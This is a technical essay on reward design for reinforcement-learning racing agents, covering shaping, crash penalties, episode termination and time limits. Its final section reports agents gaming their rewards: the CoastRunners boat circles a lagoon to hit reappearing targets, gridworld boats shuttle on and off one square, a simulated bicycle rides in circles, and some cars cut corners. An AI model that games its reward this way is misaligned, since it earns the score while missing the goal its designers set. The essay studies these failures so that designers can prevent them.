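For a racing car with Φ = p that starts at 0, this rule makes the shaping rewards sum to zero in every attempt that ends, if we ignore discounting. A car that crashes at 0.6 of a lap has collected 0.6 in shaping rewards, and the final step into a state of potential zero subtracts 0.6. A car that crashes at 0.1 also ends with zero, and so does a car that finishes the lap, so only the true reward distinguishes these attempts. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes this point for tasks that reward only reaching a goal, where all finite attempts that miss the goal get the same return. The method in that paper doesn't set the final potential to zero, and neither do ordinary progress rewards. With ordinary progress rewards, the car keeps what it earned before the crash, which helps when it is just starting to learn, but the guarantee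 no longer applies.

A designer can avoid the deduction at the finish by using the distance still to go, Φ = p − 1, which is already zero at the line. But a car that crashes at 0.6 then moves from a potential of −0.4 to 0, so it earns +0.4 for crashing, and a car that crashes near the start earns almost a full point. The best policies are still the same, because all attempts from the same start again receive the same total shaping reward, but early training can go quite differently. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used potentials of this kind in the grid with lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal earned about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. In the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the wider view died in 53% of episodes, against 22.5% with no shaping.

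Grześ also requires a potential of zero when an attempt hits a step limit, because the state it stops in depends on the agent's actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the normal potential at the limit and accepted a small error. With γ = 0.99 and 324 steps, the leftover term has a weight of only 0.04. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats this leftover term as a bias that comes with any finite horizon. The bias isn't negligible in short episodes, since the weight is still 0.37 after 100 steps.

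### Adding progress or replacing lap time with it

The theorem compares R with R + F, so it applies only when R is part of the training reward. Most racing work leaves R out. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes total time as the measure that "directly captures the main objective" but trains on progress instead. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) likewise replaces minimising lap time with maximising course progress. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) trains a drone on terms that do not measure time: a reward for reducing the distance to the next gate, a small penalty for rotating quickly, 10 points for finishing and a 10-point penalty for a collision.

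Bahrpeyma restricts the guarantee to rewards that an agent receives in addition to the task reward. A reward that replaces the task reward needs its own proof, and the late-braking example shows that no general proof can exist for discounted progress. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting both returns, which would reveal when a progress reward has replaced the task reward.

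Some designs keep lap time in the reward, including the once-per-lap strategy agents in *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies*. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) combines frequent rewards with a finish bonus that shrinks exponentially as the lap time moves away from a precomputed optimum. But the guarantee that the goal stays unchanged would cover the frequent rewards only if they were potential differences.

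It isn't hard to write down a progress reward that does qualify. Let the true reward be −Δt at each step, where Δt is the length of the step, so that without discounting a finished lap scores minus its lap time. As the potential, take minus the time that a reference car at constant speed v would need for the remaining distance. A step that covers a distance Δs raises this potential by Δs/v, and the total reward is

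Δs/v − Δt.

This is the change in the dashboard time gap to a reference lap. Progress can legitimately be added to the lap-time objective if the reward keeps the time penalty, Δt. If a designer drops Δt, progress replaces lap time as the objective. The potential is zero at the finish line, as Grześ requires, but the designer also has to set it to zero at a crash and give crashes a large penalty in the true reward. Otherwise the car can minimise its time by crashing into the first wall.

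Ng and colleagues tested nearly the same construction in 1999. Their agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8. The potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

### Does it speed up learning?

A potential can leave the best policies unchanged and still fail to help learning, or even slow it down. Along with their theorem, Ng and colleagues advise making Φ resemble the optimal value function, the best return obtainable from each state. If the two match exactly, the optimal value in the shaped task is zero in every state, and the agent hardly has to look ahead. They report that even rough approximations substantially reduced learning time.

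Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why shaping speeds up learning. An agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose value estimates start at Φ instead of zero. Adding a progress potential is therefore like starting the car with higher value estimates for places further round the track. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence holds for agents that store their estimates in a table, but not generally for neural networks, which racing agents use.

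Bahrpeyma reviews two later attempts to measure the benefit, neither of which covers every potential function. Laud and DeJong (2003) define the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When shaping makes this horizon short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task. This fits the case for progress rewards, which cut the horizon from a lap to a step. Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that certain shaped rewards reduce the experience an agent needs when it explores by seeking out novelty.

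In the grid experiments, the effect of shaping depended on the potential. In the lava task with the wider view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured an average success rate over training of 56% without shaping. The rate was 84% with a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal and 45% with one based on straight-line distance, which was not reliably different from no shaping. A progress map resembles the path-based potential because it measures distance along the road. In the wall task with the narrower view, however, 3 of 10 agents with the path-based potential never learned, while all 10 unshaped agents did. The researchers suspected the small per-step bonus that discounting creates when a potential is negative. They shifted the potential to turn this bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

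*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. But potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the scale of the reward terms, which makes it easier to tune.

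## What ending the episode at a collision teaches the agent

An agent trained on a progress reward learns to avoid walls only from how hitting them changes its reward. How cautious it becomes depends on whether the designer deducts a penalty, ends the episode, or does both. It also depends on the discount factor, which designers often set for other reasons.

### Three ways to treat a collision

If a crash adds a fixed penalty but doesn't end the run, an agent can make up for it by driving faster. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such a rule in RoboRacer competitions, where a crash adds five seconds to the lap time and the race resumes with the car at the nearest point on the centre line. Suppose a careful lap takes 60 seconds and a car going 20% faster needs 50. If we ignore the time it takes to get back up to speed, the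 faster car can crash once a lap and still finish each lap five seconds sooner than the careful one. With two crashes a lap, the cars would tie.

When termination is the only penalty for a collision, the agent loses the discounted progress it would have made in the rest of the episode. Without discounting, a car that averages 3 metres a second in a 20-second episode loses 45 metres of progress if it crashes after 5 seconds, but only 3 metres if it crashes after 19. A beginner that would have hit another wall two metres further on loses only those two metres. Termination therefore deters a skilled agent much more than a beginner, which helps learning because a beginner has to crash often to find out where the walls are.

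If the designer uses both, the agent pays the penalty and also loses the future progress.

### How much crash risk is worth taking

Suppose that an agent can choose between two policies. The safe one never crashes and earns r_s per step, so its return is V = r_s/(1−γ). The fast one earns r_f per step, but at each step it has a probability q of crashing, which costs a penalty C and ends the episode. The return W of the fast policy satisfies

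W = r_f − qC + γ(1−q)W,

because the car earns r_f, pays C with probability q, and carries on with probability 1−q. The two policies tie when W = V. Substituting V for W, and using V − γV = r_s, gives

q = (r_f − r_s) / (C + γV).

The numerator is the extra reward from driving faster for one step. The denominator is the crash penalty plus the future reward lost by ending the episode. If q is lower than the fraction, the fast policy has the higher return.

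Let r_s = 1, r_f = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, so V = 100. Without a penalty, the break-even crash probability per step is q = 0.2/99, so the agent tolerates up to one crash per 495 steps. With a penalty of C = 100, q falls to 0.2/199, or one crash per 995 steps. If the episode continues after the penalty and the crash doesn't delay the car, the car loses no future reward, and the break-even probability is q = (r_f − r_s)/C for any discount factor.

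The table also gives the fast policy's completion rate at the point where the two policies tie, for a lap that takes the safe policy 1,000 steps and the fast policy 833.

| Treatment of a crash | Steps per crash, γ = 0.99 | Completion rate | Steps per crash, γ = 0.999 | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100, episode continues | 500 | 19% | 500 | 19% |
| Termination, no penalty | 495 | 19% | 4,995 | 85% |
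| Termination and penalty of 100 | 995 | 43% | 5,495 | 86% |

With termination alone and γ = 0.99, the agent is indifferent between finishing every lap and finishing fewer than one in five, which few designers would want. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the future ten times as valuable and cuts the risk the agent tolerates to about a tenth. To get the same caution at γ = 0.99, the designer would need a penalty of 900. At γ = 0.999, a penalty of 100 makes hardly any difference.

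Without a penalty, only the ratio of the two speeds matters, so multiplying all the rewards by ten changes nothing. At γ = 0.99, a 2% gain in speed justifies one crash per 4,950 steps, so the risk worth taking shrinks as the agent approaches the limit of the car. The calculation assumes a constant risk at every step, but on a real track most of the risk is in the corners, and the agent faces a different trade-off between speed and risk at each one.

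The right amount of risk also depends on the event. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares drones that trained alone with drones that trained against a varied league of opponents. In simulated four-drone races, the drones that trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds a lap and the league-trained drones averaged 4.96. In separate tests with one to eight drones, those that trained alone crashed in 78% of cases on average, against 23% for the league-trained ones. This gap comes from the training opponents, not from a different collision rule. But the drones that trained alone also took the largest share of first places in the four-drone races, and according to the paper they may be the better choice where only winning counts. No single crash penalty could suit both that kind of race and a championship that rewards steady finishing.

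### Crashing early

In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change which policy is best, because every policy receives it. Once a crash can end the episode, only an agent that survives keeps collecting the constant. In the example above, a bonus of 1 per step raises V from 100 to 200 and makes the agent about as cautious as a penalty of 99 would. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version: a constant reward adds a term proportional to the probability of survival. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed this kind of constant, the usual "alive bonus", from their simulated walking robots so that the task reward would not already contain the safety goal.

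A cost per step does the opposite. If the safe policy earns 1 and the designer charges 1 for time, V is zero and termination no longer deters anything. If the charge is larger still, the agent loses at every step and a crash ends the losses. An agent that loses an amount m per step does better to crash at once whenever

C < m/(1−γ).

With m = 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. So a higher discount factor, which makes a successful car more careful, gives a losing car more reason to crash.

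*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move and can reach an unsafe end state in one move or the goal in two. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than the penalty for an ordinary move, the best policy is to enter it immediately. The goal becomes the better choice only when the penalty for the unsafe state exceeds 2.

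The incentive to crash is strongest early in training, when the agent is slow. Under the reward Δs/v − Δt, which combines progress with lap time, an agent that needs 200 seconds for a lap that the reference car drives in 100 loses 100 points over the lap. If the crash penalty is smaller than that, and there is no discounting, the agent scores higher by driving into the first wall than by finishing. A car faster than the reference has no such incentive, so a penalty that looks adequate for the finished policy can be too small during training.

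### Standing still

Designers who respond with a very large penalty can get a car that won't move. Under a plain progress reward, a parked car earns zero. A car that earns r per step and crashes with probability q has a return of

(r − qC) / (1 − γ(1−q)),

which is positive only if C < r/q. A beginner that earns 0.5 per step and crashes every 50 steps on average is better off parked if the penalty exceeds 25. With a penalty of 100, it would have to crash less than once in 200 steps before driving paid, and it can't get that good without driving. The same penalty of 100 barely affected the skilled car at γ = 0.999.

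*Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* sets a penalty of 100,000 for a crash at the start of an episode. The penalty shrinks exponentially with survival time, to about 37,000 after 20 seconds. A perfect step earns 120, so an immediate crash cancels the reward from more than 800 perfect steps. A standard algorithm earned negative rewards for over 350 episodes, which the paper attributes to the strict collision penalties. The same algorithm did much better when it started on a straight road and moved to harder tracks in stages.

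That system also makes standing still impossible, because the agent has no brake and cannot reduce the throttle below 60%. The per-step reward is halved when the car is slower than 5 metres a second, but this discourages slow driving only while the reward is positive. The reward can turn negative when the car's heading and slide angle are far from the reference, and driving slowly then halves the penalty.

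A collision cost can favour inactivity even if the episode never ends early. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested agents in a simulated Formula One environment with 200 road barriers. On the hardest level, no policy completed a single stage of the route, and the collision cost rose with the distance travelled, so a stationary car would have had the lowest cost.

### How large a penalty has to be

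Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty from the point of no return, such as the moment when a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. Suppose that a crash then follows within H steps. The car can earn at most r_max per step until it hits, while the alternative is at worst to stand still and earn nothing. With r_max = 1.2, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the car earns at most 11.5 before the crash. A single penalty above 12.7, which discounting over ten steps reduces to 11.5, is enough to make stopping better. With H = 50 it has to exceed 78. (In Thomas and colleagues' own formula, the agent pays a smaller amount at every step for ever after the crash, which comes to the same total.)

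These figures are far below the 900 calculated earlier because the theorem applies only to deterministic environments, where an action is either safe or certain to end in a crash. It doesn't cover a gamble on tyre grip that goes wrong once in 500 attempts.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues do allow for chance. Their penalty for undiscounted tasks is

(R_max − R_min) · D/K,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and K, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. Any larger penalty makes the best policies minimise the risk of an unsafe ending. For rewards between 0 and 1.2 and D = 1,000 steps, that is 1,200 if K = 1 and 12,000 if K = 0.1. Penalties of this size could easily keep a beginner parked, and the group found that larger penalties slowed learning.

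Their practical method therefore lets the penalty grow during training. At each unsafe ending, the program sets the penalty using the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. They tested it on a simulated robot that earned reward for moving towards a goal. A collision ended the episode and carried a cost of 1. Three standard methods learned risky policies that collected reward quickly but often crashed. The growing penalty cut failures sharply, although the robot also earned less reward.

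### Ending the episode when the car stalls

A common remedy for parked cars is to end the episode when the car has been too slow, or has made too little progress, for some time. This saves computing time and gives the agent more attempts, but under a pure progress reward it doesn't by itself change the agent's incentives, because a parked car earns zero whether or not the episode continues. To make parking unattractive, the designer has to add a penalty for stalling.

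If the penalty for stalling equals the crash penalty and there is no discounting, a car that drives any distance before crashing does better than one that never moves. Discounting can reverse this if the stall penalty comes later than the crash. Let both penalties be 100 and γ = 0.99, and suppose a beginner earns 0.5 per step for 50 steps and then crashes. Its return is about 20 − 61 = −41. Parking returns about −37 if the program waits 100 steps before declaring a stall, which is better than driving, but about −82 if it waits only 20.

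The penalty matters even more if the reward function subtracts points at every step. Without the penalty, the car can stop losing points without crashing by standing still until the cut-off ends the episode.

*Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* applies its low-progress penalty when the episode ends. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* limits each step's total reward, including its speed-based stall penalty, to between −20 and 50, so a heavier collision penalty can't push a step's reward below −20. A speed-based penalty also misses a car that drives in circles, which a progress-based penalty would catch.

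*FAST* (2025), a study of transferring skills between driving tasks, multiplies the reward by −1 whenever the car is not progressing along the track. This penalises speed in the wrong direction, but it also turns negative totals positive. A collision that made the total negative would therefore earn a positive reward if the car was not progressing at that moment.

### A time limit is not a crash

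Training episodes also end because time runs out, and a program that confuses this with a crash gives the agent false information. Many algorithms maintain a value estimate v(s), the return they expect from state s, and correct it after every step towards a target:

- after a crash, the target is r
- after any other step, it is r + γv(s′), where s′ is the next state

Bootstrapping means using the estimate v(s′) in place of rewards the agent hasn't yet collected. If a car on an open straight earns 1 per step and v(s′) is 100, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the time limit falls there and the program records a termination, the target is 1, the same as if the car had driven into a wall.

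*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends bootstrapping at the time limit when the limit is only a training convenience. Treating the limit as a real ending can make the learner badly underestimate future reward. Suppose a car never crashes and earns 1 per step in episodes of 1,000 steps, and the learner averages the returns from all moments of the episode. At γ = 0.99 it would estimate the future return at about 90 instead of 100. At γ = 0.999 the estimate would be about 370 instead of 1,000, and the tolerated crash risk would rise from one in 4,995 steps to about one in 1,840. The error would undo much of the caution that the higher discount factor was meant to produce.

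In one experiment, the group trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps. With bootstrapping at the time limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. They also suggest that the mistake can go unnoticed at first because, in some tasks, agents reach the time limit more often as they improve, so the conflicting updates appear only later in training, when performance levels off.

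If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues advise including the remaining time in the observation. In their Queue of Cars task, a car has to advance nine places to reach an exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward, while overtaking has an 80% chance but also a 10% chance of a fatal collision. With one place and one move left, overtaking is better. With unlimited time, a car that stays in the queue always reaches the exit eventually, whereas one that always overtakes gets there only about 35% of the time. To know when to switch between the two, the agent has to observe the remaining time.

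Letting an agent observe the remaining time also has a side effect. A hopping robot with this information learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the episode ended, gaining a little distance.

### Termination settings in simulators

Simulators differ in which of these choices they make for the user. racecar_gym lets the user decide whether a collision ends the episode. With termination switched off, it still reports contact with walls and opponents at every step, so the user can write a separate penalty for collisions.

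MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a documentation page for a road-driving simulator, describes a fuller scheme. At each step the car earns its progress along the lane plus a small reward for speed. When the episode ends, a terminal reward replaces the step reward: +10 for reaching the destination, or −5 for leaving the road or hitting a vehicle or object. The penalty equals the reward for five metres of progress, which a car at 80 kilometres an hour covers in less than a quarter of a second. Far from the destination, the deterrent is therefore almost entirely the lost progress. Twenty metres before the destination, a crash loses the car only about 35 points: 20 for the remaining progress, 10 for the bonus and 5 for the penalty.

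MetaDrive also returns a cost of 1, separate from the reward, when the car crashes or leaves the road. Researchers can use this cost to measure safety or to train with a limit on collisions.

In a second MetaDrive environment, the car follows a recorded trajectory and loses points for straying from it. By default, the program raises a negative step reward to zero before applying crash penalties. According to the documentation, this helps stabilise training. It also removes one reason for an untrained agent to end the episode early. However, the code then sets the reward to −1 whenever the car is on a continuous line. A car that can't get off the line loses 5 points in five steps, which equals the one-time penalty for leaving the road.

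Both simulators return separate signals for termination and truncation, which is when a time limit cuts an episode short. But MetaDrive's documentation lists the step limit among the conditions that terminate an episode, so users need to check which signal their learning algorithm receives. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* likewise lists timeouts beside collisions, with limits such as 8 seconds for crossing an intersection. The algorithm should bootstrap at that timeout unless crossing within 8 seconds is part of the task.

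### Termination as a safety constraint

Research on safe reinforcement learning often separates what an agent should maximise from what it must not do. *HASARD* (2025), a set of test environments based on a video game, offers a soft version, where the agent may commit violations up to a set limit, and a hard version, where the first violation ends the episode and forfeits the rewards.

Hard termination works badly with many constraints. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, including limits on joint torques and foot forces. When any violation ended the rewards, the robot earned no reward. An untrained robot violates some constraint almost constantly, so it rarely gets far enough to learn which actions would have been better.

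Their alternative is to terminate with a probability δ that grows with the size of the violation. In practice, the program multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1−δ instead of resetting the robot. In the racing example, where the future is worth 100, a light scrape with δ = 0.1 would reduce that value by 10, while ordinary termination would remove all of it. The car could also go on to learn to steer away from the wall. With this method, the robot earned 683 points on average and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 points and 8% for a competing constrained method.

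Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If they were, the agent could reduce its losses by violating a constraint, just as it could by crashing early. A signed progress reward breaks this assumption because it is negative whenever the car goes backwards.

Two robotics papers from October 2026 use the method, and both point out that only the worst violation at each step counts. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), on catching tumbling objects in space, describes this as an advantage because designers can add constraints without retuning the others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that several violations at once bring no larger penalty than the worst of them alone. A racing car already scraping a wall would therefore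 get no extra penalty for a lighter contact with an opponent.

Milosevic and colleagues worked out that under such methods the agent maximises the reward it collects while it "survives". Each violation reduces the chance of survival, and the designer can require a minimum survival probability. This probability is an average over training experience and doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe. It also doesn't limit the total damage, which they prove can become arbitrarily large while the survival probability stays the same, because further violations hardly matter once survival is already unlikely. A race in which a car may leave the track three times before receiving a time penalty sets a limit on the total. To use that allowance well, the agent would need to observe how many times it has already left the track.

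## How agents collect progress reward without racing as intended

An agent that never crashes can still collect a large reward without getting around the track. In the known cases, the agent could usually earn the same reward repeatedly, earn reward for approaching a goal without losing any for moving away, or earn reward for speed in any direction. An agent can also exploit errors in how progress is measured.

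### Targets that come back

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The team had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because they assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets, timing its passes to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

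OpenAI's account doesn't include the point values, but invented numbers can reproduce the 20% gap. Suppose each target is worth one point, the course has 50 targets and takes 100 seconds, and a circle through the three lagoon targets takes 5 seconds. Racing then earns 0.5 points a second and circling earns 0.6. If finishing also ends the attempt, the gap widens because the racing boat stops scoring. After 200 seconds it still has 50 points, while the circling boat has 120. But if the targets took 10 seconds to reappear, circling would earn at most 0.3 points a second, and racing would be better until the race ended.

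In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story as one of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour by AI systems. They argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or the course had no lagoon, so a designer has to examine the reward together with the environment. They call CoastRunners an Atari game, whereas OpenAI introduces it as one of the games it was training on with Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That is slightly misleading, because the agent had no separate reward for finishing, so the score replaced that goal instead of adding to it.

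The same thing happened in a battle simulation based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields, but some units could regenerate their shields. In an account published by Dharna and colleagues, Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, says the agents let the shields recover and then attacked them again, even when they could have destroyed the units. Gymnasium's *Car Racing* avoids this kind of loop by rewarding only the first visit to each tile.

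### A boat race on eight squares

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature version of the CoastRunners problem. A boat moves around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 point every step, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The boat is meant to complete laps as quickly as possible. A separate performance measure, which the agent cannot observe, counts clockwise laps minus anticlockwise ones.

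The boat can also step onto an arrow square, step back off it, and repeat.

| Behaviour | Steps per cycle | Reward per cycle | Reward per step | Reward in 100 steps | Laps in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing round the ring | 8 | 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Stepping on and off one arrow | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |

Completing laps and stepping on and off an arrow earn the same reward. If the boat starts on the square before an arrow, even the order of the rewards is the same: +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. Neither discounting nor a different arrow reward or step cost would therefore make one behaviour better than the other. They earn the same only because every second square has an arrow. With only two arrows on the ring, a lap would earn 2 × 3 − 8 = −2, while stepping on and off an arrow would still earn 1 point every two steps.

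Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to go back and forth instead of completing the race. The two behaviours earn the same reward, so a tie can be enough to spoil training. Perhaps the agents found the back-and-forth movement first, because it takes two moves to discover and a lap takes eight.

Deducting 3 points for entering an arrow square against its direction wouldn't fix the problem, because a boat that backs off an arrow enters a plain square and never triggers the deduction. The deduction would have to apply when the boat leaves an arrow square backwards. Leike and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward not being potential-based. Without discounting, a reward for the signed change in position around the ring would add up to the hidden performance measure.

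### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Suppose the agent gets one point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses none for moving away. Riding in a circle of radius r brings it 2r closer during one half and takes it 2r further away during the other, so it earns 2r points for every 2πr metres ridden. That is 1/π, or about 0.32, points per metre. Riding straight to the goal earns one point per metre, but only until the bicycle arrives. If the goal is 1,000 metres away and reaching it ends the episode, riding straight earns 1,000 points. A bicycle circling at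 a radius of 30 metres earns 60 points per circle and passes that total on its 17th circle.

With discounting, circling is less attractive, because the straight ride earns three times as much at the start. At a constant speed, and with no bonus for arriving, circling has the higher return only if

1 − e^(−D/H) < 1/π,

where D is the distance to the goal and H is the distance over which a reward loses about 63% of its weight. This requires H to be more than about 2.6 times D. For a goal 1,000 metres away, the agent would have to give substantial weight to rewards more than two and a half kilometres down the road, and few discount factors in common use reach that far.

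Reward alone may therefore not explain the circles. Randløv and Alstrøm also pointed out that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle. An agent that still falls over when it tries to ride straight can earn 0.32 points per metre by circling for much longer than it can earn 1 point per metre by riding straight. Once it has learned to circle, small changes to its steering may only make it fall, even if a better policy exists. Deducting a point for every metre the bicycle moves away from the goal removes the incentive to circle.

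### Speed in any direction

A reward for speed does not take into account where the car is going. In the simplest version of this problem, a hobbyist trained a small camera-guided robot that drove at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres a second and lost points only when it hit something. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which met the stated goal perfectly. The hobbyist then added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

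When the agent also controls its speed, circling has a cost, because a car can't take a tight circle quickly. With a sideways acceleration of at most 10 metres per second squared, a car on a circle of radius 4 metres can do √(10 × 4), or about 6.3 metres a second. On a track where a good driver averages 30, racing earns nearly five times as much. But the circling car doesn't approach any corners. If it never crashes, and a beginner at 30 metres a second does so with probability q per step, the two have the same return when

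30 / (1 − γ(1−q)) = 6.3 / (1−γ).

At γ = 0.99, this gives q of about 0.038, or one crash every 26 steps. Early in training, an agent that crashes more often than that would earn more by circling, even if a crash ends the episode without a penalty. A crash penalty would increase the advantage of circling.

Asperti and Del Brutto (2022) made speed the only positive reward in *MicroRacer*, a simple racing environment for students. They argue that speed is the natural choice when the objective is to go as fast as possible, and that more elaborate rewards can bias an agent towards inferior strategies. The sum of this reward over an episode is the distance driven, which equals progress only if the car follows the track. Two rules make driving in circles harder: the car can't turn sharply at high speed, and an episode ends with a negative reward if the car goes too slowly or leaves the track. Users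 can switch off the turning limit and the low-speed rule, but the case for rewarding speed is weaker without them.

The cosine in Moustafa and Dusparic's reward makes its speed term negative when the car faces backwards, so a full circle at constant speed earns nothing from it. But *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a driving bonus that replaces negative cosines with zero. At each step, a car moving at 2.5 metres a second or more earns

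0.00025 · max(cos α, 0),

where α is its angle to the centre line. This is the bicycle's reward again, and a circling car collects 1/π of the maximum.

Other terms in the complete reward discourage circling. One deducts C·|cos α| when the car faces backwards. Ignoring a much smaller alignment term, circling then earns a positive net reward only if C is below 0.00025. The program draws C at random from a wide range, and about 4.5% of draws fall below that threshold. Even then, reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, which a circling car would need over 3,100 steps to collect from the driving bonus. A car that can reach its next waypoint therefore has little incentive to circle, although a stuck car might.

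*Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* uses a terminal reward that deducts 10 points for turning back and another 10 for backward progress. A circling car does both within a single circle.

Speed rewards can also lead to weaving, a milder problem than circling. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) describes agents that were rewarded for keeping to a desired speed and staying near the middle of the lane. They wove from side to side because small oscillations around the centre earned almost as much as driving straight. The researchers added a third reward for pointing in the right direction.

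A progress reward would have discouraged this weaving only slightly. A car that alternates between pointing 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right of the road's direction still makes 97% as much progress as one driving straight at the same speed. Knox and colleagues warn that loopholes that only limit an agent's performance are harder to find by watching it than loopholes that dominate its behaviour. An observer would notice a boat circling in a lagoon, but could easily mistake a 3% loss of progress for imperfect training.

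### Cut corners and skipped sections

A car can collect a large unearned reward when its projection onto the centreline jumps from one leg of a hairpin to the other. If the legs are 20 metres apart across the grass and 300 metres apart by road, a car that crosses the grass is credited with 300 metres of progress for driving 20, even if the reward is signed.

*Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) describes a reward with two safeguards against leaving the track. The agent earns metres of progress along the centre line only while the car is on the racing surface, and it also pays a penalty based on

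q₁ · e · v²,

where q₁ is a weight, v is the speed, and e is the distance from the centre line, scaled so that values beyond 1 are off the track.

The first safeguard may not be enough by itself. Suppose a car needs 3 seconds to drive a chicane with 60 metres of centre line. A second car cuts straight across in 1 second, earns nothing while it is off the road, and spends the other 2 seconds on the following straight at 50 metres a second. It earns 100 metres of progress in the time the first car earns 60, so the penalty has to cancel a 40-metre advantage. At ten steps a second, with e = 1.5 and v = 50, the penalty for cutting the chicane is 10 × 1.5 × 2,500 × q₁, or 37,500q₁, so q₁ has to be at least about 0.001. If an implementation measured the first step back on the road from the last position on the road, it would also credit the skipped 60 metres, and q₁ would have to be at least about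 0.0027.

Designers partly choose where the road edges are. The test-driver system normally requires all four tyres to stay inside the white lines, but it also counts any extra space that human drivers used in the available demonstrations as road. This makes the comparison with those drivers fair, but it also lets the agent cut any corner that one of them cut.

Checkpoints prevent a car from skipping whole sections, but if the car has to pass very close to each one, they determine its line. In *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies*, O'Connor et al. (2025) place waypoints around a circuit to track progress but don't require the agent to hit them exactly, because the route through them is slower than the best one. The self-play driving system counts a waypoint as reached when the car comes within a distance drawn at random between 1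 and 3 metres. A larger radius gives the car more room to take a good racing line, but also to cut the corner.

### Faulty reward or faulty simulator

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores highly through behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules but misses the goal. The usual fix is to change the reward. In the second, the environment has bugs or lacks constraints that its designers assumed were there, and the usual fix is to repair the environment.

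Some racing failures can clearly be traced to either the reward or the simulator. A reward for the absolute change in progress, as in the formula that Brunnbauer and colleagues printed, is faulty in any simulator, however realistic. If a software bug let a car pass through a solid wall, the simulator would be at fault, and even a sound progress reward would lead an agent to exploit the bug. In other cases the fault is harder to assign. When a car grinds along a wall instead of braking, a designer could blame the reward for not penalizing contact or the simulator for giving contact too little effect on the car. Likewise, OpenAI could have changed the score in CoastRunners or stopped the targets from reappearing.

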